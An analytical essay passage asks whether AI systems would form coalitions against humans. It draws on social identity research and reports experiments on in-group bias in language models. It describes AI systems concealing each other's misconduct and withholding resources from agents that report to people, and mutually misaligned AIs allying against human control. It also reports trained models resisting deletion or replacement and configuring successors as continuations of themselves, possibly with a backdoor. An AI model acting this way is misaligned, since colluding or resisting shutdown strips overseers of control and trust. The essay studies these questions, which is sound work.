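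Historians have had a similar argument about why German soldiers kept fighting in the Second World War. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz claimed in 1948 that they did so out of loyalty to their immediate comrades. Omer Bartov replied in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that losses on the Eastern Front destroyed these small groups too quickly for that to be the main reason. He emphasised Nazi indoctrination and a brutal system of military justice, which executed around 15,000 men. If Bartov is right, an army of near-strangers can hold together under terrible conditions, but it takes years of propaganda and a credible threat of death.

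### When poorer citizens choose nation over class

These cases show that circumstances affect which group people side with, but not exactly what tips the balance. Moses Shayo (2009), in *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy*, offers a precise answer for one choice, whether poorer citizens identify with their nation or their class. A person's satisfaction is

U = π − βd² + γS

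Here π is their own income, S is the status of the group they identify with, and d is their distance from its typical member. The constants β and γ set how much distance and status matter. People judge their group's status by comparing it with another group, such as the poor with the rich or their own nation with another. Distance depends on how much attention people pay to each trait. A poor woman feels far from the average citizen when everyone is thinking about income, but she may feel close when they are thinking about language.

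She is always nearer to the typical poor person than to the typical citizen, who is richer. She therefore identifies with the nation only if its higher status makes up for the extra distance:

γ(S_nation − S_class) > β(d²_nation − d²_class)

In Shayo's example, 70% of citizens earn 50 and the rest earn 150, so the average is 80, compared with 100 in the rival nation. Taxes pay for an equal transfer to everyone, but some money is lost as the rate rises. Poor voters who identify with their class want a tax of 50%, because it narrows the gap with the rich. Those who identify with the nation want about 34%, because high taxes shrink the national income. The poor are the majority, so they get the rate they want.

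| | Tax of 34% | Tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Income of a poor citizen after tax and transfer | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Income of a rich citizen after tax and transfer | 121.5 | 105.0 |
| Status of the poor (their income minus that of the rich) | −65.9 | −50.0 |
| Status of the nation (its average minus 100) | −24.6 | −30.0 |
| Nation's lead in status | 41.3 | 20.0 |

Shayo sets β equal to γ, so the nation's lead in status only has to exceed the extra distance. A poor citizen earns 30 less than the average, so with an attention weight of 0.03 on income, the extra distance is 0.03 × 30² = 27. At a tax of 34%, the lead is 41.3, which exceeds 27, so the poor identify with the nation and vote for 34% again. At 50%, the lead is only 20, so they identify with their class and vote for 50% again. Two countries with the same economy could therefore settle into different loyalties because their past tax rates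 differed.

Suppose a country starts with the 50% tax. A military triumph that raised the nation's status by more than 7 would make the poor switch their loyalty from class to nation. So would a foreign threat that drew attention away from income. If the weight on income fell from 0.03 to 0.02, the extra distance would fall to 18, below 20. The poor would then vote for the lower tax, and the nation's lead would grow to 41.3. They would stay loyal to the nation even after the threat passed and the weight returned to 0.03. Only a weight above about 0.046 would bring them back to their class.

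Differences among the poor have a similar effect. If immigration makes the working class more varied, native workers have less in common with its typical member, and some identify with the nation instead. Marx described something like this among English workers who resented the Irish.

Shayo compared the model with survey data from the 1990s. In most rich democracies, people who were very proud of their nationality wanted less redistribution than others with the same income, though not in Belgium, Italy or Spain. Across long-established democracies, differences in national identification statistically explained 60% to 72% of the differences in redistribution. These are correlations, and the model implies that the influence runs both ways.

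The sacrifices are also small. In the example, a poor citizen's income is highest, at 55.6, under a tax of 37.5%, and a tax of 34% lowers it by less than 0.1. Because a single vote almost never decides an election, voting for the nation has almost no expected effect on an individual's income. The model explains which group people side with better than it explains how much they will give up for it.

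Groups influence people through norms as well as through status and distance. *Social Identity and Economic Policy* (Shayo, 2020) reviews evidence that people who identify with a group conform to its norms, in areas as different as hiring and law enforcement. A state that can teach and enforce a norm of sacrifice may therefore get more from its citizens than the redistribution example implies.

### How long a common enemy keeps people together

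There is some evidence that a common enemy unites a group. Kai Gehring (2022), in *Can External Threats Foster a European Union Identity?*, compared EU member states before and after Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine. Identification with the EU and trust in its institutions rose in the countries most exposed to Russia, relative to the others. But ethnic Russians in those countries saw the invasion differently, and their views moved further from the majority's, so the threat united only the people who felt threatened by it.

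Such unity often fades. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% just before the 11 September 2001 attacks to 90% later that month, but was below 60% by early 2003. Presidential approval is a poor measure of solidarity among citizens, but wartime surges in support typically fade like this. In France, the political truce of 1914 had broken down by 1917, when soldiers mutinied, workers went on strike and the socialists left the government. Shayo suggests that anger at war profiteers made class differences more prominent again, which in his model would mean a higher weight on income.

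Allies can fall out even faster once their enemy is gone. Vietnamese and Cambodian communists both fought US-backed forces until 1975, with Chinese support. By 1977, Cambodian forces were raiding Vietnam. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, and China attacked Vietnam two months later. Anderson opens his book with these wars because the governments shared a revolutionary ideology, yet barely tried to justify the fighting in Marxist terms.

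War seems to have a more lasting effect on smaller communities. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced wartime violence tended to cooperate more and take a larger part in community life, often years later. There were some signs that they were generous mainly to members of their own group. The effect may persist because neighbours who have survived a war together have relationships to maintain afterwards.

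Institutions can also preserve unity after a threat has gone. The wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union fell apart within about two years of Germany's defeat. NATO, which has a permanent headquarters and a joint command, still exists decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members also had more in common to begin with, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The conditions that recur

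Five conditions appear again and again in these cases. Most of them raise w, but sanctions raise s and common fate lowers c.

| Condition | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Raise w by teaching people that they belong together, and p by making cooperation more reliable | Schools in France and Tanzania |
| Sanctions | Raise s | Communities that shunned Union deserters |
| Shared experience | Raises w, perhaps briefly | African football |
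| Common fate | Lowers c, because refusing to help also harms the person who refuses | Citizens of a country facing invasion |
| A rival group | Raises w by making the shared category more prominent | The larger effect of beating a football rival |

Nations at war usually have all five, so we can't tell from their history which are essential. In 1914 the working class had employers as a rival and some shared experience, but the International could not punish a party that broke its pledge. Sanctions seem to matter most where loyalty requires great sacrifice. They also make override hardest to detect, because a soldier who fears a firing squad may be fighting to protect himself rather than out of loyalty.

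### What would make "AI" bind

If this view is right, AI systems will not side with each other just because they share a label, but people or the systems themselves could create conditions that make them do so. Common fate would be the easiest of these conditions to create by accident. If governments responded to one system's misconduct by shutting down every advanced model, each system that wanted to keep running would have a reason to conceal the others' misconduct. Penalizing only the offending system would not give the others this reason.

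People could also easily give AI systems a rival group. If they constantly describe the future as a contest between humans and AI, they make that contrast more prominent than the many that could divide AI systems from each other. Anderson's account of colonial censuses suggests that people can adopt a classification that outsiders imposed on them. In Shayo's terms, a threat to all AI systems would draw attention to what they share, such as the possibility of being deleted, and away from their different goals. This assumes that a system cares about something like group status, which may not be true.

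Sanctions are the most worrying condition because they work without group feeling. Agents that controlled something other agents needed, such as computing power or access to tools, could withhold it from any that reported them to people. Even an agent with no concern for other AIs would then have a selfish reason not to report them. Developers have stronger sanctions for now, since they can retrain a system or switch it off, and on this view that advantage will matter more than any sense of kinship between AIs.

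Developers could also train a model to see itself as part of a team with the people it works for, much as Tanzania's schools taught children to see themselves as Tanzanians. The Union army's experience suggests that working alongside particular people for a long time might strengthen this tie more than lessons about humanity in general.

An alliance of AI systems against human control might well break up after it had won, as the communist alliance in Indochina did, but by then people might have lost the power to benefit from the split. Knowing beforehand which conditions bring such an alliance together would be more useful. Experimenters could tell some agents only that their counterpart is also an AI, and tell others that both will be shut down if either fails. This view predicts little favouritism in the first group and much more in the second.

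## Whether human group psychology carries over to AI systems

The four views yield forecasts about AI systems only if whatever makes people side with their group also operates in machines. It does operate in the people who make the forecasts, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks it distorts what they expect of AI systems, including how much they expect the systems to act together.

### Tribal thinking about AI

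Hanson recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people whose opinions varied widely. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he concluded that the best single explanation of their disagreements is how strongly each person sides with humans against AIs, which he calls "othering" the AIs. People who favor their own nation tend to think worse of foreigners and to believe that foreigners share some essential character. Hanson argues that people who favor humans similarly expect AIs to be less varied, more selfish and deceptive, and better able to coordinate a violent revolution.

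His evidence is that these beliefs tend to go together, which he would find puzzling if group feeling did not contribute to them. He allows that the beliefs could also influence the feeling. Anyone who expects training to give AI systems goals unlike ours already has a reason to expect deception and a struggle for power, regardless of how they feel about machines. But that expectation gives them no reason to think the systems will resemble each other, since goals unlike ours can also differ from one another. So group feeling may better explain why people picture AIs as a bloc than why they fear them.

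Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replied that Hanson's charge holds only if future AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people, overthrow governments or create a future that we would find worthless. If AIs are more likely to do these things, then fearing them more isn't prejudice. Carlsmith imagined Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder people, and argued that you would be right to keep him away from power.

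Hanson defends the premise by arguing that companies will build early AIs to fill human roles, so the systems will share many human values and habits. He also argues that law and competition will keep the peace as they do now. Carlsmith thinks a system could fit into the human economy without human values, and that laws may not restrain AIs once they hold most of the hard power. His replies are good reasons to worry about AIs in general, but they don't show that AIs would unite.

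Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic of arguments for AI risk, pointed out this gap in a comment below the essay. He wrote that Hanson was also denying that AIs will form a natural coalition. He compared AIs to smart people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else. They don't, because few of them see smart people as their group and their interests are too diverse for a common front to serve them. Barnett concluded that we shouldn't treat many AIs as a single agent, even when they are copies of one model. He also saw no strong reason to expect an AI trained to catch deception to side with deceptive AIs, since it might not think of itself as an AI opposed to humans.

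He added that plotters have to reveal their intentions to anyone they recruit, and any recruit may give them away. This risk grows quickly with the number of recruits. If each recruit independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, it has about a 36% chance of staying secret with 20 recruits and about a 5% chance with 60.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs with their own goals to integrate into society and campaign for legal rights instead of overthrowing governments by surprise. If conflicts did break out, people would probably be on more than one side. An escaped system would have good reason to look for human allies, and a hostile government might welcome it. Each side would then include both people and AIs, so the conflict would not be one of humans against AIs.

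The comparison with smart people makes Barnett's case look stronger than it is. In a war on everyone else, smart people would be fighting their own parents, friends and neighbours, whereas AI systems have no families and have different kinds of ties to people. Governments have also never considered shutting down every smart person at once, so smart people have had no common fate to unite them. Another reader replied to Barnett that he seemed to be assuming a world with many reliably aligned AIs. Without them, the reader thought, the results for people could be much the same whether or not the AIs formed a united coalition.

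### Alliances without loyalty

Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, arguing that AIs with conflicting goals would ally against people even if they felt nothing for each other. He disputes the proposal that people could control several very capable AIs by setting them against one another, for instance by making one supervise another. He expects the AIs to make a deal that excludes people.

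AI systems might side with each other without communicating. Ruthenis assumes that better reasoners come to reason more alike, so each AI could work out what the others would do. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well can give the police matching alibis without agreeing on the details, while a third man they hardly know gives a different story and looks like the liar. On this argument, people would be in the third man's position, unable to predict the AIs as well as the AIs predict each other.

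The AIs could also build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own, then give it all their resources. This would address the problem that worried Christia's weaker militias, which was that no one could make the winner keep its promises. People could not safely join the bargain, because they could not check whether the successor had the goals its builders claimed. Ruthenis grants that building the successor might be hard, since each AI could try to tilt it towards its own goals.

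He thinks none of this is strictly necessary. Powerful parties negotiate with each other far more often than with weak ones, and each round gives them another chance to protect their interests at the expense of whoever is absent. In his example, a tribe tries to play off two colonial powers that hate each other. Each power takes the tribe's offer seriously, but the two meet many more times before they next meet the tribe, and they eventually divide the territory.

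Loyalty matters little here, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a plot has an even chance of bringing two AIs a total of 100 units of whatever they want, which they would split equally. If failure leaves them with nothing, joining is worth 25 units to each. People who want one of the AIs to report the plot have to offer it more than that.

| What changes | Value of joining to one AI |
|---|---|
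| Nothing | 25 |
| It cares about the other AI's gains with a weight of 0.1 | 27.5 |
| It thinks there is only an even chance that the other will share | 12.5 |
| Ten AIs must share the gains, with the same chance of success | 5 |
| People would punish a failed plotter with a loss of 20 | 15 |

The weight of 0.1 raises the price of a report from 25 to 27.5, whereas doubt about the partner halves it. Ruthenis's case therefore depends on trust and on how well AIs could bargain. In the inequality, this means a large p·r, with w at zero.

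One reader disputed the essay's history, pointing out that rival colonisers fought constantly and rarely cooperated, and that a Native American nation's choice of European ally could greatly affect its fate. The same reader expected AIs whose goals partly match ours to side with people, while thoroughly selfish AIs would ally out of necessity and split up if they won. Another reader objected that software companies usually run a service that answers one request and then forgets it. Such a service might assess a hospital patient's treatment and a building's structure within the same second, with no chance to negotiate. This is a good objection for one-off requests, but not for agents that keep shared records.

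### Why people keep track of sides

People's evolutionary history helps explain their loyalties. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the loss to the helper. Relatedness is a half for a full sister and an eighth for a first cousin. If the benefit is 10 and the loss is 4, selection would favour helping the sister (5 against 4) but not the cousin (1.25 against 4). Strangers who share a taste in painting are hardly related, so kinship can't explain why they favour each other.

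Alliances are a better candidate for what people evolved to notice. People have always hunted, fought and shared food with others who were not close kin, and misjudging who was on whose side could be fatal. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, proposed that people sort each other by race only as a by-product of a capacity that evolved for detecting alliances. On this account, people notice race where it has been a good clue to who sides with whom. If that is right, they should notice it less when a better clue appears.

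To test this, they showed participants photographs of eight men from two basketball teams that had fought the season before. Each team had two black and two white members. Participants watched the men trade accusations, one sentence at a time, and then had to remember who had said what. Their mistakes indicate how they had mentally sorted the men. Someone who has sorted them by race will more often mistake one white man for another than for a black man, while someone who has sorted them by team will more often confuse teammates with each other than with opponents.

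*The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014) compares a condition in which all the men wore grey shirts with one in which each team wore its own colour. A parallel version put men and women on both teams. The paper reports the results as effect sizes, where 0 means no sorting and 1 is the maximum.

| What participants sorted by | Everyone in grey | Teams in different colours |
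|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Race | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Race, in a repeat with other photographs | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Sex | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Earlier researchers had found it easy to reduce racial stereotyping, but according to *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, nobody had reported a way to reduce how much people sort others by race.

The effect has turned out to be real but smaller than it first appeared. In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014) repeated the experiment with 463 people after publishing their methods and criteria for success. Team colours reduced the excess of same-race mistakes from 1.77 to 1.24 per person, or about 30%, and raised the excess of same-team mistakes from 0.50 to 3.50. So people readily picked up the new alliances but still noticed race.

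People notice new alliances even when the groups are not rivals. Pietraszewski and colleagues replaced the hostile teams with volunteers from two charities, who chatted amiably about building houses and feeding people. The volunteers all wore the same grey shirts, but participants still sorted them by charity, and sorted them less by race than in a conversation without groups. Sorting by sex did not change. Remembering who belongs to which charity is very different from making sacrifices for it, but people presumably need to know who is on each side before they can favor one.

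Nothing in ordinary AI training resembles this history. Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to produce answers that people or automated graders rate highly. No model descends from ancestors whose survival depended on their alliances, and a model's training score usually doesn't depend on whether another model does well. Developers could create that dependence by training several agents on a task and rewarding them as a team, which might well teach an agent to treat its teammates as extensions of itself. But an agent's teammates would be a much narrower group than AIs in general, and developers could put people on the team.

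If an AI system did somehow acquire a capacity like the one Kurzban and colleagues describe, the label "AI" should influence it less when a better clue to cooperation is available, such as working on the same project. But the result for sex suggests that some distinctions remain influential whatever teams people form. No one has shown whether the distinction between humans and AIs would behave more like race or sex.

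### What human writing could teach a model

A model might acquire group bias without the history that produced it in people. To predict how a story continues, it has to learn how soldiers treat their comrades and how strikers talk about someone who crosses the picket line. Training text contains an enormous number of such cases, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* attributed the identity bias it found in models to this kind of text. Carlsmith asks for an explanation of why a human tendency would appear in AI, and this kind of cause provides one.

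A model can learn what loyalty looks like without being loyal, however. It can write the speech of a conscript who would die for his regiment, just as a novelist can write a convincing bigot. How the model acts when it isn't playing a role depends on the character that later training reinforces. The human writing that models learn from is also full of deserters, informers and friendships across enemy lines.

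Even a model that had learned to favour its own side could identify that side in different ways. When writers say "we" about a whole species, they mean humans, so a model that adopted their standpoint would count itself among people. But developers then train it to answer as an assistant that describes itself as an AI. Science fiction includes both machines that unite against their makers and machines that die for them. Training text can therefore teach a model to favour its own side without teaching it that its side is other AIs.

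Published predictions of AI solidarity could also influence the outcome, because later models learn from them what AIs supposedly do. If a model expects other AIs to help each other, its estimate of p rises, and it has more reason to help them even if it has no loyalty to them. People also write about AIs that report each other's misconduct, which could have the opposite effect.

### Where one AI ends and another begins

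People rarely doubt that someone they are helping is a separate person, but it can be unclear whether two AI systems are separate. A developer may run thousands of instances of a model at once, all with the same weights (the numbers learned in training), and then release a successor trained partly on the older model's output. Biologists face a similar puzzle with Pando, a grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks and a single root system. Cutting down one trunk doesn't kill the others, yet in some respects the whole grove is one organism.

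Developers have mostly left the question open. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) examines the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's document forbids the assistant from pursuing self-preservation for its own sake, but defines the assistant only as the participant the user talks to. Anthropic's document describes its model, Claude, as a character that an underlying network produces, and treats the relation between the two as an open question.

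Hao and Ho then tested what happens when a developer decides what a model's "I" refers to. They trained separate versions of each of five openly available models to identify with one of five things: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal, or the model's preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that covered only what "I" refers to and what would end it. The researchers removed anything that expressed a wish or a value judgement.

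The training still changed what the models chose. Versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and versions that identified with their running instance became 52 points more likely to reject a proposal to end it. But in 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became more willing to let people change features they did not identify with.

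Hao and Ho also told the models about a second deployment identical to their own and asked whether that deployment was them. In another test, people proposed shutting the model down and giving its work either to an identical deployment or to an unrelated model that was just as good at the job.

| What the model identifies with | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts replacement by it | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
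|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The untrained models did not favour a copy, and accepted the unrelated replacement slightly more often. After training, four of the five types of trained model strongly preferred the copy. Those four also approved making an extra copy of themselves, for no practical benefit, in 42% to 53% of answers, compared with 15% before training.

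Group loyalty is a poor description of this. If an AI counts a copy as itself, the copy's gain is its own gain, and the inequality needs no w. Giving up 4 so that a copy gains 10 leaves the AI 6 ahead by its own reckoning. An onlooker would see one AI make a sacrifice for another, but the choice would be like skipping dessert today to be healthier next year. So if a model favours its copies, that is only weak evidence that it would favour an AI with different goals from another company.

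None of the five identities includes all AIs. Models that identified with their family were less willing than untrained ones to accept an unrelated model in their place, so a wider self went together with more resistance to other AIs. Under Hao and Ho's goal-based definition, any system that pursues the same objective is the same self. Taken literally, this might include a human organisation and exclude a copy given a different objective.

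The same uncertainty applies when two instances of a model negotiate with each other, one for a buyer and one for a seller. The model is bargaining with itself if the weights are the self, but with an opponent if the goal is the self. Barnett's warning against treating copies as one agent looks sound in this case, but it could be badly wrong in others. If the 20 recruits to the plot were copies that always made the same choice, the chance of nobody reporting it would be 95% instead of 36%. Real copies receive different instructions and information, so the true figure would probably be in between.

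Hao and Ho's experiment tested only how models chose between options in imaginary situations, without tools or the ability to act. The researchers trained each version only once, on a small set of artificial dialogues, and did not test whether the effect would persist after further training.

In their most troubling result, they told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and could configure it. Untrained models almost always made the successor follow the human operator. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. Wanting to continue itself could motivate a model to plant the hidden backdoor that lets a later model escape, even if it doesn't care about AIs in general.

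### How far "being AI" meets the conditions

An AI system could be loyal to its model family, or to the developer and users it works for, as easily as to AI systems in general. These narrower loyalties are cross-cutting ties. When a coding agent reviews the work of a rival company's model, the two share the label "AI", but the agent and its user share a task, a record of past work and perhaps an interest in the project's success.

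The table compares the three attachments on the five conditions that recur in the history of nations, armies and movements, and on Tajfel and Turner's requirement that members define themselves by the group. The entries are judgements about how companies currently build and run AI systems.

| Condition | All AI systems | One model family | Developers and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | No lasting ones of their own | Partly: one developer trains every member | Yes: training, instructions and written rules of conduct |
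| Sanctions | Weak: AIs seldom control what other AIs need | Weak, for the same reason | Strong: people can retrain a system, restrict it or switch it off |
| Shared experience | Similar training text, but few events in common | Much the same training, but separate conversations | Sometimes: long projects, if the system keeps a memory |
| Common fate | Weak, unless governments shut down all advanced models together | Strong: a fault in one copy is usually a fault in all | Partly: a useful product keeps running, but a company can profit by replacing it |
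| A rival group | Possibly: humans, if people keep describing a contest with AI | Possibly: other companies' models | Yes, in some tasks: competitors, attackers or the other party to a deal |
| Members define themselves by it | Unclear: assistants call themselves AI, which may not affect what they do | Can be: a little training was enough in Hao and Ho's models | Partly: developers train the role of a helpful assistant |

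The main weakness of AI systems' tie to developers and users is that it depends heavily on sanctions. A system that cooperates only because people can switch it off has no reason to keep cooperating once they lose that ability.

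## Whether AI systems favour other AIs as such

To show that AI systems favour each other because they are AIs, experimenters have to compare how the systems treat AIs with how they treat people in the same position, since a model that helps another model might help anyone just as readily. Experimenters also have to separate "AI" from narrower groups, because a model might favour its own family or, as Hao and Ho's results suggest, a copy that it counts as itself. Researchers made several comparisons of this kind in 2025 and 2026 and found that models respond readily to group labels, but that "AI" is not an especially powerful one.

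### Dividing points between agents and people

Language models learn the human habit of dividing people into "us" and "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models sentences to complete, including some that began "We are". The models tended to favour the speaker's group and disparage others, much as people do. But the "we" in such a sentence could be any group, so the result doesn't show that models favour other AIs.

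In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated Tajfel's matrix experiment with AI agents to see how they respond to a group label. They created 64 agents with GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, told each one that it was a student, and split them at random into two groups. Each agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of thirteen columns. Column 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the member of the agent's own group.

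In another version, all 64 agents formed one group, and Wang and colleagues told them that the other group was entirely human. The table shows the average column that agents chose when one recipient came from each group.

| What each point for the agent's own group took from the other group | Both groups were agents | The other group was human |
|---|---|---|
| Two points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
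| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between about 6.5 and 7.1, close to an even split. Agents therefore favoured their own group over another group of agents, and did so most when this took the fewest points from the outsider. In the middle row, for example, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column 4 gave the insider 15 and the outsider 9. The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human.

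If a bare label were enough to produce favouritism, the result should have been the opposite, because the human version drew the clearest contrast between AIs and people. Wang and colleagues think models pick up group favouritism from human writing but also learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which holds the favouritism back. They report that the norm depends on the agent believing the others are human, so favouritism can return when it doubts this.

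The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of AI solidarity. The instructions called the agents students, so it isn't clear that they thought of their own group as AIs even when the other group was human. The instructions also told each agent that its outcome would depend on what others gave it, a feature of the Bristol experiments that Rabbie and his colleagues objected to. An agent might therefore have favoured its group in the hope of getting more back. But that doesn't easily explain why agents divided the points evenly in the human version, where they could have hoped for the same return.

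### Favouritism that a count of bad behaviour would miss

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, studied agents over a longer series of interactions. Each simulation had twenty agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and could compliment it, criticise it, cooperate with it, gossip to it, offer it an alliance, or do nothing in particular. Fixed rules converted these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which started at 0.5. For instance, a compliment raised trust by 0.15 and criticism lowered it by the same amount. Agents could see their own scores for the others, so an early favour could influence later choices.

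Lee ran the simulation with six fairly small, openly available models. When the prompts hid the group labels, agents treated both groups alike. When the prompts showed the labels, agents built on all six models treated their own group better. Agents built on Meta's Llama model, for example, were about 12 percentage points more likely to compliment a member of their own group than an outsider, to whom they more often gave a neutral response. Each compliment adds 0.15 to trust, so that difference comes to about 0.018 more trust per meeting. By the end of the simulations, agents trusted their own group more than the other by between 0.014 and 0.100, depending on the model, and the gap was still growing.

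The size of those gaps depends on Lee's scoring rules, as Lee points out, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in a real system. The form of the favouritism is more useful. When agents could see the labels, they took much the same mix of actions and were no more hostile overall, but they directed the kinder actions towards their own group. A company that checked its agents by counting insults and complaints would therefore miss the favouritism.

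In some simulations Lee also rationed two of the friendly actions, cooperating and offering an alliance, which reduced the favouritism. But the rationing also limited how much trust any agent could build, so this doesn't show that scarcity made the agents fairer. Both Kappa and Tilon consisted of AI agents, so these results show that AIs can easily be divided from one another, which is nearly the opposite of solidarity.

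### Seven wrong answers

*LLMs Trust Their Own* compares AIs with humans directly. The researchers tested twelve models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on nine sets of questions that ranged from comparing the lengths of lines to university science and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers had invented these participants and written their answers in advance. The conformity rate is the share of such questions on which the model switched to the wrong answer.

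Models switched 13.3% of the time when they had no information about the seven. The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions telling the model its group, and put a group label beside each participant's answer. They used three pairs of groups: AI assistants and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, and a Group Blue and Group Green that meant nothing. The last column of the table comes from a repeat in which models explained their reasoning before answering.

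| How the researchers divided participants | Conformity to own group | Conformity to the other group | Gap, in percentage points | Gap when models reasoned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 | 0.7 |

Models followed a wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it came from participants labelled as AIs, 13.3% when the participants were unlabelled, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The rate for AIs was reliably higher than the rate for unlabelled participants, but the rate for humans was not reliably lower, so the models gave extra weight to AIs but did not clearly discount people.

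The researchers stress that AI participants raised conformity more than any other in-group did, but the margin was only about a point. The gap in conformity between meaningless colour groups was more than twice as wide as the gap between AIs and humans, mainly because models strongly discounted the other colour.

The researchers suggest two reasons why the models did not treat humans this way. Developers train models to defer to people, which may override the tendency to discount an out-group. Or the models may have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, in which case the 11.8% and the 13.3% measure nearly the same thing. Either explanation would fit Wang and colleagues' result that agents treat a human group unusually well.

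People show a much larger group effect. In *Knowing What to Think by Knowing Who You Are*, Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) found that people conformed to an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% of the time when it came from another, a gap of 50 points compared with 5.6 for the AI label. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a model's training text evidently does not give it as strong a group feeling as people have.

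Conformity also differs from favour, since a model that adopts the wrong answer of seven AIs does not benefit them. It treats their answer as better evidence, and on a science question it may have some reason to trust an AI assistant more than a random person. This can't be the whole explanation, because the labels Blue and Green don't indicate who is likely to be right. But another experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own* suggests that reliability matters more than group membership.

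In that experiment, the researchers described participants as systems with or without a safety credential, which meant that a system had been trained or audited to follow human safety rules. Models adopted a wrong answer 19.6% of the time when it came from systems with the credential and 6.2% of the time when it came from systems without it. Models told that they lacked the credential did not favour others without it over unlabelled participants. This suggests that a misaligned system could not rely on other models to trust it just because it was an AI. It might have more success with a false credential, since the models had no way of checking the claim.

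### One human against six AIs

The researchers also let one of the seven participants give the right answer. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that a single dissenter cut people's rate of conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when six AIs gave the wrong answer and one human gave the right one, models followed the AIs 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when all seven were AIs. When the groups were marked by colour instead, the increase was larger, from 16.4% to 22.5%, so the effect does not depend on the dissenter being human. One outsider's objection seems to make models more aware of the line between the groups.

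This could matter at work. If several AI reviewers approve a change to a program and one person objects, an AI agent deciding whose comments to act on might be more likely to side with the AI reviewers than if the person had said nothing. The researchers mention a case like this, but they tested only multiple-choice questions with scripted participants and a single round of answers.

Much of the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. Conformity to unlabelled participants fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the rates for AIs (8.1%) and humans (7.4%) no longer differed reliably from that. Conformity with one human dissenter was 6.9%. Models' explanations sometimes leave out what influenced their answers, but that cannot account for the fall, because these figures count the answers themselves.

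Most of the strongest systems of 2026 reason before answering, so the smaller gap is a better guide to how they behave. But reasoning costs money, and companies often use quicker, cheaper models for routine decisions, which are also the ones people are least likely to check.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training shapes this behaviour. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their models explain which agents' instructions a model should obey, but not how much weight to give another agent's opinion. A preference for AI opinions might therefore be a side effect of general training, or the result of something developers did on purpose and haven't described.

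### Loyalty or a taste in prose

Models seem to favour text written by other models. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between products, academic papers or films from short descriptions, some written by people and some by models. The models tended to choose the items described by models. If companies let AI systems shortlist suppliers or job applicants, people who write their own descriptions could lose out to those who have a model write them.

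This may have nothing to do with group membership. Developers reward models for writing in a certain style, so a model might rate that style highly wherever it finds it. The models' descriptions may also have been more persuasive. On the other hand, people treat accents both as a matter of taste and as a sign of where someone belongs, and a model could treat prose style similarly. To do so, it would have to recognise the style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models can recognise their own writing to some extent, and that those better at recognising it also favour it more.

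Experimenters could separate the two explanations by labelling some human texts as AI-written and some AI texts as human-written. A model that prefers AI prose would still choose the AI texts, while a model loyal to AIs would choose the texts labelled as AI-written. Unlike loyalty to AIs, a preference for AI prose gives a model no reason to conceal another system's misconduct, and it benefits anyone who uses an AI to write.

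There is a little evidence on what models do when they know the source. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* describes an experiment in which eight models decided whether to delegate a task to a human expert or an algorithm. The researchers either asked the models how much they trusted each or showed them examples of how each had performed. The models had no consistent bias towards either. People often distrust algorithms even when the algorithms do better, so a model that imitates human writing could easily pick up a prejudice against machines as well as one in their favour.

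### Protecting a colleague

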